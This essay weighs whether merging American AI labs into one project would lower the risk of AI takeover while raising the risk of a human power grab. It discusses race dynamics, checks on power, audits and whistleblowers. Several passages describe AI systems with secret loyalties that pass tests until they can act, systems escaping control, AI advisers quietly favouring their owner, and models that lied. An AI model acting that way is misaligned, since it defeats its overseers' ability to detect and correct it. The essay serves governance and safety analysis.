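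The effect of a merger on the race with China is unclear. Davidson and Hadshar focus on the size of the American lead, because a country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling chips saved the merged project five months, its lead would grow from 6 months to 11. But if China responded with its own national project and saved eight months, the American lead would shrink to 3 months. If bureaucracy then delayed the American project by four months, China would be ahead.

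China might also try harder to steal the project's models, or slow the project down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead. Davidson and Hadshar suspect merging would intensify the international race, but they say they could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond.

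Readers who commented on their analysis disagreed about whether merging projects would speed up AI. One thought it would slow progress massively, and pointed to nuclear fusion, where research slowed after most government funding went to a single reactor design. Another replied that fusion had first needed better materials and electronics. The Manhattan Project is a poor test of whether merging speeds up research, because hardly anyone in the West was trying to build an atomic bomb before it began. If a merger slowed AI, safety researchers would have more time, provided China didn't overtake the project.

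### The checks that would disappear

Competing labs employ experts who could recognise misconduct at a rival, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models at competitive prices to keep their customers. A single project could sell weaker models at monopoly prices and keep the best ones for itself, which would give it an advantage over everyone else, including the officials supervising it.

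Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to work more closely with the American government than several labs could, partly because there is only one president. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, which is about companies rather than governments, argues that even a leading private lab has to answer to its investors and its suppliers of computing power. A project with government money would depend much less on investors, so merging the labs would weaken that check too.

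AI could also weaken a much older check on power. *Extreme power concentration*, a report from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with an obedient AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade so many people that its plans were acceptable.

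80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a fictional merger called Project Fortress. The American government puts all AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. These systems subtly favour the company. The other members can't tell because they rely on the same systems for information, so their majority gives them little control.

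*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that a project able to take over the world would be objectionable even if its leaders were kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy. It also argues that great power frees people from the social pressures that usually keep them decent, and attracts people who want to abuse it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

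### The case for merging anyway

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, and one dangerous system could be enough to cause disaster. The reader thinks attacking people is easier than protecting them, so a safe system might not help much if another lab built a dangerous one three months later. Engineered pandemics, for example, may be easier to start than to stop.

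If each new system has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of three is dangerous is 14%, whether three labs build one each or a single project builds all three. Merging the labs lowers this risk only if the single project builds fewer risky systems or learns more between them. If it used each safe system to halve the danger of the next, the total risk from three would be 8.5%. A single project might find it easier to learn between systems because only one organisation would have to agree to stop and investigate.

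Davidson replied that one responsible lab could make every other lab safer by finding and sharing a way to align powerful AI, or by showing through experiments that ordinary training methods produce systems that seek power. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader found the point about experimental evidence encouraging but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their rivals.

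Both later became somewhat more pessimistic about competition. AI companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. A partial merger could keep one rival as a check while reducing the pressure to race. In Gan's main case, the risk is also much lower with two racing labs than with three.

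Davidson and Hadshar say they could change their minds if only a single project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation couldn't restrain a race between American labs. They would also reconsider if someone designed reliable limits on a single project's power, or if an AI takeover were much more likely than they think. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. The urn argument would be much weaker if defence turned out to be easier than attack, or if a merged project took as many risks as the separate labs did.

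### How each risk feeds the other

Fast progress makes both dangers worse because it gives safety researchers less time to understand a system and courts and voters less time to restrain its owners. A president with a four-year term could oversee several generations of AI before the next election. If AI also speeds up AI research, one developer might gain a large lead before anyone else could respond.

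AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secrecy likewise increases both the risk of losing control and the concentration of power. If only 20 researchers know about a new model, outsiders can't find its faults or object to how its owners plan to use it. Some secrecy is still necessary, because publishing a model's weights would make it available to criminals. A developer could keep the weights private but disclose what the model can do and let trusted outsiders test it.

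The prospect of concentrated power can also cause a race. A company that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has more to lose by coming second than one that expects the winner to earn slightly higher profits. In Armstrong's model, this resembles a rise in enmity, which increases the risk of disaster. Limits on what the winner could do with its AI might therefore make the race safer and also protect everyone else.

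Secret loyalties combine the two dangers most directly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company has its models trained to serve the executive's private interests. Each generation of models helps build the next and passes on the loyalty. Eventually the models run parts of the government and the military, and the executive can use them to seize power.

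The executive would control these systems, but the government responsible for them would not. For the government, this would be a loss of control, because the systems would act against its intentions and it couldn't correct them. A misaligned model could pass on an unintended goal in the same way, without serving any human. In either case, the systems might behave well in every test until they had an opportunity to act.

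Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could hide a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer outsiders would know enough to find it. But they also say that a chief executive in a fierce race could more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal the loyalty.

Concentrated power can also make a loss of control more damaging. If one project's AI ran a country's army, tax system and power grid and then escaped human control, it would already have access to all three, and other organisations might have no comparable system to help stop it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) accepts that central institutions can make a society more stable, but warns that too much centralisation creates brittle "single points of failure".

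People could also lose control without any system escaping. In another 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher David Duvenaud argues that AI could be aligned with particular people or groups and still take civilisation in a direction nobody wants. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes how this might happen. Companies replace workers with AI to keep up with their rivals, then use their growing wealth to change laws and attitudes so that they can replace more. Davidson adds in an 80,000 Hours interview that countries may no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to remain competitive.

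Merging the developers wouldn't stop this process, because banks, factories and armies would still compete to use the merged project's AI. A merger could even make the process harder to reverse if people who had lost their jobs also had no alternative supplier and little influence over the government.

Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can sometimes increase the risk that someone uses it to seize power. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to seize power might hesitate to use AI if they thought it might turn on them. Solving that problem would make AI a more dependable tool for them. Training systems to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners, would reduce the danger of a coup, but only if someone could verify that the training had worked.

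### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create a single project, but recommends safeguards in case it does. Congress could give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Either junior staff or senior leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the estimates wouldn't come only from the people managing that risk.

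Warnings would also have to reach the board quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would have several safety teams working on different approaches, which could preserve some of the variety that independent labs provide.

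These safeguards would depend on people inside the project following the rules. A president could replace a board or persuade Congress to weaken it, while a rival lab has a reason to expose misconduct even against the president's wishes. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider internal checks less robust than having separate projects.

One compromise would have a single project train the most powerful models and test their safety, while more than five private companies adapted them and sold access. Davidson and Hadshar like this idea because it could prevent a domestic race without giving the project control of the whole market. *AI centralization and the One Ring* considers a similar arrangement but points out that the project would remain a single point of control, since it could stop supplying a company that displeased it.

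Several countries could also share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers how such a project might work, and *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes it mainly as a safer alternative to a purely American project. If China joined, an international project could also end a race that American regulators can't control, but such an agreement seems unlikely.

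Bostrom would instead leave development to companies and open their ownership to investors around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents this as more practical than a Manhattan-style project if AGI arrives soon. Worldwide ownership would spread the profits more widely, but small shareholders might have little say over how the companies used their AI.

*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety, objects to any plan that relies on concentrating power temporarily. It argues that no company, government or AI system should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that centralising power may never lead to a decentralised future. The leaders of a single project could promise to disband it once the danger had passed, but they would also be the ones deciding whether it had.

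### An illustrative trade-off

As an invented example, suppose merging the labs would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 7% but raise the risk of a human power grab from 3% to 8%. If we treat the two disasters as separate outcomes, merging lowers the risk of the first by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of the second by 5.

If a takeover counts as a loss of 1 and a power grab as a loss of *h*, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.03*h* without the merger and 0.07 + 0.08*h* with it. Merging therefore lowers the expected loss only if a power grab is less than 0.6 times as bad as a takeover. If the two were equally bad, merging would raise the expected loss from 0.13 to 0.15.

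The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Takeover risk | Power-grab risk | Merging helps if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 10% to 7% | 3% to 8% | 0.6 |
| China speeds up in response | 10% to 9% | 3% to 8% | 0.2 |
| The project has strong checks | 10% to 7% | 3% to 5% | 1.5 |
| Takeover is much more likely | 40% to 28% | 3% to 8% | 2.4 |

In the last row, merging cuts the takeover risk by the same proportion as in the main example, but that is now 12 percentage points. Two people could therefore agree on the proportion by which merging changes each risk and still disagree about whether to merge. If merging made a takeover more likely, for example by provoking China, it would be harmful for any positive value of *h*.

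People also disagree about *h*. Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, leans towards a value above 1. Developers train AI to be honest and kind, while a person willing to seize the world is likely to be unusually selfish and might be vengeful or sadistic. But the essay gives reasons for a lower value too. If an AI system seized power, its training would have failed in at least one important way, so its other values might also be bad. Future systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. Most people at least care about happiness and friendship, and an AI system might not.

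A merger that looks better than doing nothing could still be a mistake if a workable safety rule for separate labs were available. Suppose such a rule would cut the takeover risk to 8% and raise the power-grab risk only slightly, to 3.5%. Merging would then be better than the rule only if a power grab were less than about 0.22 times as bad as a takeover.

### Measures that lower both risks

The table gives the likely direction of each measure's effects compared with several lightly regulated labs.

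| Measure | Risk of losing control | Risk of a human power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits for hidden goals | Lower | Lower |
| Whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower |
| Independent public safety research | Lower if it doesn't speed up the race | Lower |
| Safety rules for every lab | Lower | Little change if courts can restrain the regulator |
| Merging the labs | Lower at home, unclear abroad | Higher |
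| Making the leader share its weights | Higher if this narrows its lead | Lower |

Audits help with both risks because an auditor can look for a hidden goal without knowing whether a person or an accident of training put it there. 80,000 Hours notes that audits make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. Auditors need access to the models the developer uses internally, since a coup or an escape could happen before any public release. They also need independence from the government, because a head of state could order the developer to build a secret loyalty into a model.

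Whistleblowers can reveal both reckless development and a planned power grab. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends protecting staff who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring them to show a "substantial and specific danger". Staff could also raise concerns anonymously through a representative, using a process that must resolve disputes as well as record them.

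This protection will weaken if AI replaces the potential witnesses. If 50 employees knew about a dangerous plan and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 92% chance of at least one report. With five employees, the chance would be 23%. Developers may therefore need to keep people in sensitive jobs even when AI could do the work more cheaply, or give AI systems a secure way to report crimes.

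In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a publicly supported research commons where scientists could study frontier AI without joining a private lab. Konwinski argues that safety depends on correcting mistakes, which is easier when more people can challenge a developer's assumptions. The commons would have less money than the largest labs, but could try methods they overlook. It would lower the risk of losing control if it tested models and shared safety methods, but if it discovered much more powerful AI designs, it could become another competitor in the race.

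Rules that bind several labs can slow a race without merging the labs. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, for example, that labs could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. One reader argued that such strict regulation would amount to centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar use "centralisation" only for a single project that does all the training, because a regulator that can stop a lab doesn't automatically gain control of its AI.

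The regulator could still abuse its position. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. For instance, a president might approve training only for loyal companies. Published criteria and appeals to independent courts would make this harder. Giving legislators and outside auditors access to the same AI as the executive would also help them notice such abuse.

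Measures that spread capability often reduce the risk of concentrated power but raise the risk of losing control. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a leading lab could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, but in Armstrong's model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. It would also give more organisations a model that could escape their control. Requiring the leader to sell cheap access through its own servers would spread many of the benefits and let the leader monitor the model and shut it down, but customers would still need the leader's permission to use it.
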